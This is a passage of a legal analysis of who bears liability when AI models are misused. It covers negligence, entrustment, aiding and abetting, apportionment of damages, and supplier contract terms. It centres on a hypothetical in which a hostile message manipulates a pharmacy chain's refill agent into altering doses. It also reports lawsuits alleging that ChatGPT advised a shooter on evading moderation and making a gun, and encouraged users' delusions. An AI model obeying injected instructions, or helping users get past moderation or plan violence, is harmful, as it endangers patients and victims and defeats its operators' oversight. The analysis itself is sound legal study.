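Ramakrishnan argues against a general rule that would hold suppliers liable for every misuse regardless of fault. He imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet, and another that makes mass e-mail so efficient that a malware peddler reaches many more computers. He thinks it implausible that the developer in either case should be liable simply for releasing the model. In a third example, a university takes a copy of a model's weights, carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and misdiagnoses a patient. The university may properly be liable, but he would not hold the developer liable unless it had some reason to expect carelessness.

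He adds that strict liability is harder to justify for foundation models than for narrow AI. The maker of a system that only reads X-rays can think through the likely abuses, but a foundation model has so many uses that its supplier can't foresee every abuse or easily insure against it. He also worries that strict liability would make suppliers withhold useful services.

His examples favor his conclusion because the models in them do nothing that a careful developer would want to prevent. That isn't true of a model that helps with a break-in when rival models would have refused. His best argument is probably that negligence law, unlike a general rule of strict liability, can distinguish between these cases.

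Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded several AI companies, would protect suppliers much more. In a June 2024 post he argued that liability should arise only from specific implementations designed to meet particular customers' needs. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He said that if the law made motor makers pay for every harmful use, they would stop making useful motors.

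Ramakrishnan calls immunity for enabling misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible." He does not define the exact duty suppliers should owe instead, and he accepts that courts may often need to limit that duty because of the same concerns about insurance and lost benefits.

Ng's rule would have odd effects in the worked examples. It would not protect the supplier in the stranger variant, because a general assistant is an application too. In the pharmacy case it would protect the supplier completely, even if the supplier had left out a defense that every competitor used and that the chain could not add itself. The motor comparison fails here because a motor does not follow instructions from strangers.

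A court could take a middle position, requiring reasonable care against physical injury from known kinds of attack but finding no duty where a model only taught a skill that people ordinarily use for good. A judge can rule this way under negligence law without waiting for a statute.

### Negligent entrustment

Negligent entrustment is the clearest case in which someone who provides a dangerous thing is liable for what another person does with it. Under § 390 of the Restatement (Second), a supplier is liable if it provides a movable object to someone it knows or has reason to know is likely to use it dangerously. Everytown Law's *Negligent Entrustment Exception*, a guide by a gun-control group's lawyers, reports that many states have adopted the section. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Herland v. Izatt*, Utah's highest court held that gun owners likewise owe a duty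 when they supply guns to intoxicated people.

Negligent entrustment depends on knowledge of a particular person. In Delana v. CED Sales (2016), a mother telephoned a Missouri gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one anyway, and within hours she killed her father. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed the mother's claim to proceed. The shop could not have been liable on this theory merely for knowing that some of its customers were dangerous.

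A supplier that finds a user planning an attack and leaves the account open is like the gun shop. The pharmacy case is different because the supplier provided its model to a legitimate business and never chose to serve the outsider. The patients might have an argument if the chain had told the supplier's staff that its agent would change doses unsupervised, because the supplier would then have reason to know that this customer planned to use the model dangerously.

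The word "chattel" is an obstacle because a hosted model is not a movable object and never leaves the supplier. *Elements Defined*, a chapter in a guide to Colorado law, says the state limits the rule to those who possess the object, or have a right to possess it, and supply it directly to the user. Courts can also refuse to apply the rule to companies further up a chain of sales. According to Everytown Law, an Illinois trial court dismissed such a claim against Smith & Wesson in April 2025 because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the gun maker was the seller at the wholesale and retail level. A model supplier could make the same argument when its customers, or a reseller, dealt with the attacker.

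Section 308 may suit hosted models better than § 390. The Colorado Bar Association notes that the drafters described § 390 as a special application of § 308, which concerns letting someone use a thing, or engage in an activity, that is under the defendant's control. A hosted model fits that description, unlike downloaded weights. Plaintiffs would still need to show that the supplier knew, or should have known, what the particular user was likely to do.

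### Aiding and abetting

A victim may also sue the supplier for aiding and abetting the attacker. As in Garcia's suit against Google, this claim requires more than carelessness. The U.S. Supreme Court has decided three cases on liability for helping wrongdoers since 2023, and the defendants won all of them.

The first, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal antiterrorism law, alleging that the companies knew the Islamic State was using their platforms, recommended its content to interested users, and removed too little of it. The Court held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing." The more direct the help, the more readily a court may infer that the defendant meant to take part. The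 companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and the relatives did not allege that it had used their platforms to plan the attack.

In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principles to seven American gun makers. Mexico alleged that they supplied dealers they knew were selling illegally to traffickers, failed to control their distribution networks, and designed guns to appeal to drug cartels. The Court accepted that the makers knew some dealers broke the law. But Mexico had not identified the dealers or the criminal sales, and failing to police a distribution network was only "passive nonfeasance," or inaction. An ordinary merchant does not become liable by knowing that some customers will misuse her goods.

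The Court contrasted this with a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction it had upheld in 1943. That pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, while a typical physician bought 400 smaller ones a year. It offered him discounts, pressed him to buy more, and kept selling to him after the authorities warned it.

*Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, criticizes the Court for treating the gun makers' alleged failures as inaction and thereby expanding the industry's already extensive protection from suits. The criticism has some force, since choosing whom to supply is an action. But Mexico did not name particular dealers or sales, which would have seriously weakened its case even under a broader rule.

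The third case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), concerned copyright. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices about subscribers who were illegally sharing music. Cox ended service to only 32 subscribers for infringement, but to hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded $1 billion. The Court reversed, holding that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and is not liable merely for knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

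Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought that the majority had narrowed liability too far. In her view, ordinary aiding-and-abetting law should also apply, and a court can sometimes infer intent from what a defendant knew. For example, someone who gives a gun to a person they are certain will shoot someone with it may have intentionally aided the shooting, even without wanting anyone hurt. Cox could not learn enough from the notices it received to support such an inference, because many people can share one internet connection.

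All three rulings interpreted federal statutes, so a state court hearing an ordinary tort claim doesn't have to follow them, but they are still likely to persuade many judges. Like a phone company, a supplier with millions of users knows that some of them are criminals, but this general knowledge won't make it an accomplice. The patients' claim in the pharmacy case would fail simply because neither company meant to help the outsider.

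A chatbot differs from the platforms in Taamneh, which transmitted most content without inspecting it, because it composes a new answer for each user. A victim in the stranger variant could argue that this answer directly helped the attacker. She would still have to prove what the company knew, and its employees never see most conversations. Her claim would be far stronger if employees had read the attacker's conversation and allowed it to continue.

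A plaintiff who cannot prove aiding and abetting can still sue for negligence. In *Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers who use a service for crime, but it left open the possibility that such a duty sometimes exists.

### Suits over violence by chatbot users

Plaintiffs are now filing real cases like the stranger variant, though often without a jailbreak. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful death, according to Dupré (2026), *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. Many concern Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10.

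OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) covers the first seven federal suits, in which families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of providing a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT. Thirty more complaints followed in September. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that they accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety. The victims and their families also allege aiding and abetting, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

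The most important fact for these claims is that OpenAI had noticed her. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, relays press accounts that the company flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed calling the police, but the company decided against it. She later used ChatGPT again. Another press account alleges that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and making a gun.

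OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. It says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. That duty comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her.

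The comparison with Tarasoff favors OpenAI on some points. A therapist knows the patient and is professionally trained to judge danger, and OpenAI says the law gives it no similar role. But the comparison matters mainly to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. If the plaintiffs can prove that ChatGPT gave the shooter practical help, they can argue that OpenAI's own conduct increased the risk, and they would not need to show a special relationship. They would still have to prove that the help contributed to the killings.

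The rulings so far barely address duty. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Jacqueline Corley refused to keep the chat excerpts wholly secret, and OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending in early December. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to dismiss or pause a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT told him that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. OpenAI based its motion on a related case in state court, so the denial does not establish that the company owed the mother a duty.

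Other cases remain at the stage of allegations and arguments. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and gave her a "personalized plan" to kill him. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI has argued that it had no duty to warn.

### Section 230, free speech and purely economic loss

A plaintiff who establishes a duty may still face other barriers, including Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The law protects a forum that hosts a criminal's post, but it is a poor fit for a chatbot's answer, because the model generates the text and the statute does not protect a company for information that it helped to create or develop. A supplier could argue that the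 model only transforms what users type and what other people wrote in its training data. At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that text generated by AI might fall outside the protection, though remarks at oral argument are not binding. The defense is even weaker in the pharmacy case, because the patients complain about a changed dose and not about anything the agent published.

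The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle when the model contributed only words. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the Florida State attack is contesting this defense. In Garcia, the suit over a teenager's death, the judge was not prepared at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Even if a model's output is speech, its legal protection has limits. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. A model supplier would not concede this, so Rice is most useful against a company that markets its model for crime. Courts are also unlikely to treat an agent's instruction to change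 a prescription, like a pharmacist's typing error, as protected expression.

In the theft variant, the main barrier to liability is the rule against negligence claims for purely economic loss. In 2019, California's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak drove residents out of the area, because it saw no clear way to limit such claims once it allowed them. Ramakrishnan notes that the rule could also complicate recovery if a model taught a novice to hack into a bank and steal a customer's funds.

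Some courts make an exception for stolen data. In Dittman v. UPMC (2018), thieves stole the records of about 62,000 employees from a Pennsylvania hospital system and used some of the records to file false tax returns. The state's highest court held that the employer had a duty to use reasonable care in storing data it had required its employees to provide. It also held that the thieves' crime did not remove this duty and that the economic-loss rule did not bar the claim.

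The chain's patients could rely on Dittman, since they had to give the chain their data to get their medicine. Their claim against the supplier would be harder to make because the supplier never asked them for anything, even though their records passed through its computers. Patients whose data the attacker copied but never used may have no case in federal court against either company. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm does not by itself entitle a person to sue for damages in federal court.

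## How damages are divided among supplier, integrator and attacker

Suppose the patients overcome these obstacles and prove that the pharmacy chain and the model supplier were both careless. The two companies and the attacker have then together caused $10 million of harm, but the attacker, who intended it, is missing. States differ on whether the companies or the patients should bear his share of the damages.

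### What the attacker owes

The attacker is liable to the patients for all of their damages. Someone who deliberately makes another person swallow a harmful dose commits battery, even if he never touches her. In the theft variant, he also commits fraud or conversion (taking another person's property).

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bars sending a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorization, and "damage" includes impairing the integrity of data. Changing doses through the agent would probably qualify, though a defense lawyer could dispute that a message in ordinary English is a command. Victims can sue in certain cases, including those involving physical injury or interference with medical care. But the Act defines damage and loss mostly in terms of computers and data, so it suits the chain's claim against the attacker better than the patients' claims.

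Collecting the money is much harder. Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, notes that most standard liability insurance does not cover harm the insured causes on purpose. Bankruptcy generally does not erase a debt for intentional harm, but that helps the patients only if the attacker later has assets to collect.

Microsoft, which can pursue attackers better than almost anyone, sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 over the abuse of its hosted AI service. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen customer credentials and custom software to break into its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models, and that they made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The complaint relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, copyright, trademark and racketeering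 statutes, and Virginia's law on trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) and interference with contracts.

By February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Microsoft argued that it could sue foreign defendants in Virginia partly because they had used web addresses ending in .org and .net, and the companies that run those registries are in Reston, Virginia.

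The suit did disrupt the group. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the court let the company seize a website the group relied on, and some members began blaming each other. Microsoft's timeline of its cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, lists seized domains and lost criminal revenue as results but doesn't mention damages. Similarly, Justia's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021) records that an earlier suit against unidentified defendants ended in a default judgment and a permanent injunction.

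Such orders can help a company stop an attack, but they don't compensate the patients. Criminal cases may not bring them much money either. According to Microsoft's timeline, an Egyptian court sentenced members of a different group to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000. That is 0.3% of the patients' losses, and fines usually go to the state.

### How a jury sets the shares

In 2000 the American Law Institute published a separate Restatement on dividing damages, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability. The Institute says it did so because nearly every state had adopted some form of comparative liability, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of responsibility.

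Under Section 8, the jury sets each party's percentage based on the nature of that party's conduct and how strongly the conduct was connected to the injury. The nature of the conduct includes what the party knew about the risk and whether it intended the harm. In the pharmacy case, assume the jury assigns 60% to the attacker because he acted on purpose, 25% to the chain because it let the agent override dose limits, and 15% to the supplier because its model lacked a defense that competitors used.

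Another jury could easily choose different numbers. The drafters accept that nobody can precisely compare intentional with negligent conduct, and Bublick objects that § 8 gives jurors almost no standard for doing so. In an Arizona case she describes, an emergency operator wrongly gave a domestic violence call low priority and the caller was murdered. The jury put 75% of the fault on the city and 25% on the murderer. In an Indiana case about a murder at a motel, the jury put 97% on the murderer and 2% on the motel's owner.

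If each company had to pay only its own share, the patients would collect $7.5 million using the share of fault the Arizona jury assigned to the criminal, but $300,000 using the Indiana jury's, for the same injuries and the same mistakes by the companies.

### Several liability, joint liability and the absent attacker

Under several liability (§ 11), each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages, so the chain pays $2.5 million and the supplier pays $1.5 million. The patients do not recover the attacker's $6 million share.

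Under joint and several liability (§ 10), the patients may demand the whole $10 million from either company, and that company must then try to recover money from the others. The patients can't recover more than their total harm (*Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*).

The Restatement doesn't choose between these rules for ordinary negligent defendants. Section 17 leaves the choice to state law, and the drafters then set out five versions, or "tracks":

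- joint and several liability
- several liability
- joint and several liability, with uncollectible shares reallocated among the remaining parties
- joint and several liability only for defendants above a threshold percentage
- different rules for different types of damages, such as medical bills and pain

With reallocation, the companies divide the attacker's 60% in proportion to their own shares. A company with share *s* then pays

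$10 million × s / (1 − a)

where *a* is the attacker's share. The chain pays $10 million × 0.25 / 0.40, or $6.25 million, and the supplier pays $3.75 million. Had the patients been partly at fault, they would have borne some of the reallocated loss too.

With reallocation, the attacker's percentage of fault has almost no effect on what the companies pay. If the jury had assigned him 90% and divided the rest between the companies in a 25-to-15 ratio, they would still pay $6.25 million and $3.75 million. They would also pay those amounts in a state that leaves the attacker off the verdict form, as long as the jury kept the same ratio between them.

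States differ on whether an unidentified person can have a share of the fault. Bublick cites an Arizona case in which the court compared a bar's negligence with the fault of an unknown attacker. This matters in the pharmacy case because, under several liability, any share assigned to a person nobody can find is deducted from what the patients receive.

### Contribution and indemnity between the companies

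A company that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others under § 23. If the chain pays the patients $10 million, it can recover $1.5 million from the supplier and has a claim against the attacker for $6 million. Since that claim is worthless, the chain ends up paying $8.5 million. If the supplier pays the patients instead, it recovers $2.5 million from the chain and ends up paying $7.5 million.

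On these figures, whichever company the patients chose to collect from would bear the attacker's share. That is hard to defend, because the patients have no reason to care about fairness between the companies. A court can avoid this by dividing the attacker's uncollectible $6 million between the two companies. Some states instead divide contribution equally, according to a FindLaw reference article. If the court counted only the two companies, each would then pay $5 million, a poor result for the supplier.

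The Restatement allows an intentional wrongdoer to seek contribution. If the attacker paid the patients in full, he could seek $2.5 million from the chain and $1.5 million from the supplier. Bublick finds this hard to justify in most cases. Traditionally, an intentional wrongdoer had to reimburse a negligent one in full.

§ 22 limits indemnity, which is complete reimbursement. Unless a contract provides for it, indemnity is mainly available to a party that was liable only because of someone else's wrong, such as an employer that must pay for an employee's carelessness or a shop that innocently sold a defective product. Arizona's supreme court similarly allows indemnity without a contract only to a party whose liability was derivative or imputed, in an opinion available on FindLaw.

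The chain would probably fail if it asked the supplier to reimburse everything, because it made its own mistake in choosing to let the agent change doses without a pharmacist. A cloud business that only resold access to the model, and did nothing careless, would have a better claim to indemnity from the supplier.

### The special rule for failing to prevent an intentional tort

Under Section 14, a defendant that is liable for failing to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional tort owes the intentional wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as its own, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. The reason is that a hotel with a duty to keep out robbers should not be able to reduce the damages it owes by assigning fault to the robber.

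If § 14 applies to the chain, the chain owes its own 25% share plus the attacker's 60%, or $8.5 million. If it applies to the supplier instead, the supplier owes its own 15% plus the attacker's 60%, or $7.5 million. If it applies to both, the patients can collect the attacker's $6 million from either company, but only once.

The table shows who finally bears the loss if the attacker pays nothing and both companies can pay. The rows for joint and several liability assume the company that pays first recovers only the other company's original share.

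| Rule | Chain | Supplier | Patients' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Attacker's share reallocated | $6.25 million | $3.75 million | none |
| Joint and several, chain pays first | $8.5 million | $1.5 million | none |
| Joint and several, supplier pays first | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | none |
| Several, with § 14 for the chain only | $8.5 million | $1.5 million | none |
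| Several, with § 14 for the supplier only | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | none |

Section 14 is still narrower than full joint and several liability because it does not make one careless company pay the other's share. If the chain went bankrupt before paying anything, the supplier would owe $10 million under joint and several liability. Under § 14 it would owe at most $7.5 million, and the patients would not recover the chain's $2.5 million share.

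Whether § 14 covers either company depends on the word "specific." In the drafters' example, which Bublick discusses, a driver deliberately rams another car, and that car's airbag fails because of a defect. The airbag's maker does not have to pay the driver's share, because airbags protect people in crashes generally, not only deliberate ones.

The chain could make a similar argument about the missing dose limit. Such a limit protects patients from a model's own errors as well as from hostile messages, so the chain could say that it failed to guard against wrong doses in general. The patients would do better to accuse the chain of a security failure because it let outsiders' messages control the agent. Published warnings about manipulated prescriptions would support that accusation.

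The supplier has less room for this argument, because the safeguard its model lacked exists mainly to stop people who are trying to cause harm. The supplier might reply that it sold a weak component and never undertook to protect anyone. If that reply failed and the chain's argument succeeded, § 14 would make the supplier liable for the attacker's share, even though the supplier had the smaller share of the fault. That seems backward to anyone who thinks the chain was more careless, but it follows from the purpose of each precaution.

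Whether § 14 applies can also depend on timing. Bublick contrasts an employer that fails to protect a gas station attendant from an attack with one that fails to take the injured attendant to a hospital. Section 14 covers the first failure but apparently not the second. If the chain discovered the altered doses and waited a week to warn patients, its liability for the delay might fall outside § 14 because the intentional tort had already happened.

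The attacker's purpose could also complicate the case. If he wanted to show that the agent was insecure and did not expect anyone to take the wrong dose, the companies could argue that he was reckless toward the patients but committed no intentional tort against them. The patients would then have to argue about the state of mind of someone they had never found, even though their injuries would be the same whatever he intended.

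In the stranger variant, § 14 would have a simpler effect because the supplier is the only company involved. If a jury assigned 80% of the fault to the user and 20% to the supplier, several liability would leave the victim with a fifth of her damages. Section 14 would make the supplier pay the full amount if its fault was failing to prevent this kind of attack.

### What the states do

States have not followed the Restatement consistently, starting with whether a jury may compare negligence with intent at all. When Bublick reviewed the cases in 2003, most courts that had faced the question refused to compare a negligent defendant's fault with an intentional defendant's, but a growing minority did.

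Indiana allows a negligent defendant's fault to be compared with an intentional attacker's. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013, FindLaw), the state's supreme court considered a murder at a motel. The owner had hired the murderer for maintenance work without asking about his criminal record and had given him a master key card. The man quit after two days, and nobody took back the card or deactivated it. The motel had also had four armed robberies in less than four years.

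The victim's family was awarded $2.07 million in damages, but the owner's 2% share came to only $41,400. The trial judge thought the percentages went against the evidence and ordered a new trial on them. Indiana's supreme court upheld that order but rejected § 14. The state's statute requires juries to consider intentional acts, replaces joint liability with several liability, and allows no contribution between wrongdoers. The court thought it would be inconsistent to make the owner pay the murderer's share with no right to recover it from him.

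That reasoning follows from the statute, but the companies have less reason to complain than it might seem. A right to recover $6 million from an untraceable attacker would be worth nothing, as Microsoft's cases suggest. The court did leave victims one option, noting that a jury may assign a careless property owner a larger share than the criminal.

Texas generally imposes joint and several liability only on a defendant with more than 50% of the responsibility, and it lets a defendant ask the jury to assign a share to an unknown criminal. In the pharmacy case, the chain would pay $2.5 million and the supplier $1.5 million, the same as under pure several liability.

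Texas's older rule would have given a very different result. The American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability*, a list from a group that campaigns to limit such liability, describes a 1987 statute that generally exempted defendants with less than 20% of the fault from joint liability. The exemption didn't apply if the plaintiff was blameless and the defendant's share was above 10%. The patients did nothing wrong, so the chain and the supplier would both have been jointly liable for the full $10 million.

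Florida also has several liability, but its supreme court held in Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald (1997) that a negligent defendant may not shift liability to a criminal whose act was a foreseeable result of the defendant's negligence. A 2023 statute requires juries to consider everyone's fault, including the criminal's, in suits over crimes on commercial or other real property. An online refill agent is not real property, so the 1997 rule probably still applies to it. With no share for the attacker, the chain would pay $6.25 million and the supplier $3.75 million if the jury kept the same ratio between them.

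In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. Bublick cites a federal appeals decision that read California's law as requiring a comparison between negligent and intentional defendants. If $4 million of the patients' damages were economic and $6 million were for pain, they could collect the whole $4 million and 40% of the rest, for a total of $6.4 million. The rule would be hardest on patients with severe pain but no lost wages, such as retirees.

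Different rules may apply in the theft variant. The Restatement does not automatically compare the parties' responsibility in many claims for purely economic loss, and suggests that special policy reasons may make doing so inappropriate.

### Who should bear the attacker's share?

A supplier would find it unfair to pay $7.5 million if a jury assigned it 15% of the blame. It did not know the patients, choose the agent's permissions, or want anyone hurt. Indiana's supreme court adds that the legislature ended joint liability in exchange for removing an old rule under which a plaintiff who was even slightly careless recovered nothing. The patients in the pharmacy case gain little from that trade because they were not careless.

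Goldberg and Zipursky have a different objection, which concerns companies several steps removed from the harm. They warn against treating a defendant's responsibility for another person's wrong as a question of percentages. A judge might let a weak claim against the supplier reach the jury on the assumption that the supplier will pay only a small share, but under § 14 or joint liability the supplier could have to pay most of the damages. The supplier therefore needs the judge to rule carefully on whether it owed a duty before anyone discusses percentages.

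Once a court has found that duty and a jury has found a breach, the patients have a strong answer, because each company's mistake was a cause of the whole injury. A 15% share means the supplier was less to blame than the others, not that it caused only 15% of each overdose.

Bublick varies the airbag example. If the car had slid on ice into a tree and the same defective airbag had failed, the maker would have paid for all the injuries the airbag should have prevented. Because a criminal hit the car, the maker pays less and the victim recovers less. The pharmacy case is odd in the same way. If the model had changed the doses by mistake, the two companies would have owed the full $10 million between them. Under several liability, they owe $6 million less because an attacker was involved, even if they were supposed to guard against him.

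Dividing damages between a negligent defendant and intentional attackers can leave the negligent defendant owing very little, as a Nebraska case shows. Teena Brandon reported a rape to a county sheriff, who did not arrest the rapists, and within a week they murdered her. The trial court assigned 85% of the noneconomic damages to the murderers and entered judgment against the county for $17,360.97. Nebraska's supreme court reversed the division because state law did not allow a comparison between negligent and intentional defendants.

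A small percentage of fault does not always mean slight negligence, which weakens companies' common objection that joint liability makes a slightly negligent defendant pay for a criminal. The motel's owner received 2% because the jury compared him with a murderer, although the trial judge listed eleven facts suggesting that guests were poorly protected. Threshold rules have the same weakness, because a malicious enough attacker can push every company below the threshold, however careless it was. A legislature that wanted to protect minor defendants could require that the companies be compared only with one another, which would give the chain 62.5% and the supplier 37.5%.

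The Restatement also has critics on the plaintiffs' side. Vandall calls it a thinly veiled attempt to get judges to adopt limits on liability that not every legislature would pass. That description fits § 14 badly, because the section makes some careless defendants pay much more than they would under several liability. His criticism is more persuasive for cases outside § 14, where a judge who follows the Restatement in a several-liability state may leave the victim to bear the criminal's unpaid share.

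Bublick prefers to keep intentional wrongdoers out of the comparison. She favors the Uniform Apportionment of Tort Responsibility Act, a model statute that by default compares only other kinds of fault and reallocates shares that can't be collected. For states that do include intentional wrongdoers, she suggests asking jurors who should pay the attacker's share if he can't. Without that question, jurors in the pharmacy case may not realize that assigning 60% to the attacker reduces the patients' recovery by $6 million.

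For physical injuries that a company had a duty to prevent, reallocation seems the fairest of these rules because the patients are paid and neither company bears the attacker's share alone. The supplier still pays two and a half times its original percentage, which is a drawback, but the patients had even less chance than the supplier to prevent the attack.

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company's resources limit what victims can collect from it, so reallocation still depends on companies that can pay. If the integrator were a startup with $1 million and no insurance, the patients would collect $2.5 million in all under several liability, but joint liability would let them seek the other $9 million from the supplier.

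## How contracts and insurance move the loss

With the attacker's share reallocated, the pharmacy chain owes the patients $6.25 million and the model supplier owes $3.75 million. But the two companies' contract, made before the attack, may require one to reimburse the other. Insurers may then pay part of what remains. The patients had no say in these arrangements, which can affect how much money they can collect.

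### The suppliers' standard terms

A large customer can negotiate with a model supplier, but many integrators click to accept its published terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a customer build the model into products for its own users. The customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. It is also responsible for all activity under its account, which presumably includes a thief's use of a stolen API key, at least as between the customer and Anthropic.

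OpenAI's standard business agreement has a similar structure. This section compares the May 2025 version, which OpenAI replaced in January 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) separately set out the rules for particular products. Meta's Llama 4, a model with downloadable weights, has a shorter license under which Meta promises the integrator almost nothing.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Llama 4 license |
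|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Customer and its users must follow the usage policy | Customer must not let users break OpenAI's policies or bypass safety measures | Licensee must follow Meta's acceptable use policy |
| Warranties | Almost none; the service comes "as is" | Service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | None; the model comes "as is" |
| Limit on liability | Last 12 months' fees, for either company | Last 12 months' payments, for either company, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct | Meta owes no lost profits or indirect damages |
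| Supplier indemnifies | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Nothing |
| Customer indemnifies | Claims over its inputs, or over use that breaks the usage policy | Claims over its applications or content, or over use that breaks the agreement | Claims over its use or distribution of the model |
| Altered safeguards | No indemnity for claims that arise from the customer's modifications | No indemnity for outputs if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use safety features | No indemnity to lose |

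The caps in the two hosted agreements protect both companies, but they don't apply to the indemnities, which are very unequal. The supplier promises to cover claims that its service infringed a copyright or patent, while the customer's promise can extend to claims by people who were physically hurt. If the pharmacy chain pays $500,000 a year in fees, the supplier's ordinary liability to the chain is capped at $500,000, but the chain's duty to reimburse the supplier for the patients' claims has no cap.

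Some clauses deal specifically with medicine and agents. Under OpenAI's 2026 service terms, its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and customers are responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for oversight that suits the possible consequences. Under Amazon Web Services' terms (AWS, 2026), its AI services are not for clinical use on their own, and a customer who uses them that way is "responsible for liability that may arise." An earlier AWS policy (2025) also forbids customers to let others use the services for certain harmful purposes.

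A deployer that rents another company's model through a cloud provider may have to accept two sets of terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, for example, reproduces Anthropic's terms, including the duty to follow Anthropic's usage policy. The deployer would then need to know which company must indemnify it and which company it has agreed to indemnify.

A supplier sued by the patients could also cite the medical clauses as evidence that it discouraged this kind of use. The clauses are too general, though, to count as a warning about hostile messages.

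### Indemnities that depend on safeguards

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out what customers of its Azure OpenAI Service must do before Microsoft will defend them against certain intellectual property claims. They must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test their product for copied material, and keep the results. For open-ended text or code generation, they must also turn on a jailbreak filter and set it to block. A customer that asks for a defense must prove it met these conditions. When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing product, customers usually get six months to comply.

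Google Cloud likewise offers to cover intellectual property claims on the assumption that the customer follows responsible AI practices.

Suppliers therefore already know how to reward integrators for keeping safeguards in place. The jailbreak filter is meant to protect Microsoft from copyright claims, but a similar filter might have stopped the hostile message in the pharmacy case. A pharmacy chain that kept such a filter running would still get no indemnity for an injured patient. Suppliers may have covered copyright claims but not injuries because they control the training data and can roughly estimate the copyright risk, while the risk of injury depends on what each customer connects to the model.

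### Moving the whole $10 million to the chain

The customer indemnity would apply most simply under OpenAI's wording, because the refill agent is an application the chain built and the patients' lawsuit relates to it. The chain would have to reimburse the supplier's $3.75 million and pay its own $6.25 million, for a total of $10 million, plus the supplier's legal fees.

Anthropic's wording is narrower, so the supplier would have to prove one more thing. It could argue that the hostile message was one of the chain's inputs, because the chain's software submitted it to the model, or that the chain broke the usage policy. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review certain health advice and decisions before they reached consumers, and the chain had no pharmacist checking the doses. The chain might reply that its agent processed refills and gave no medical advice,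 but that is hard to reconcile with the agent's power to change a dose.

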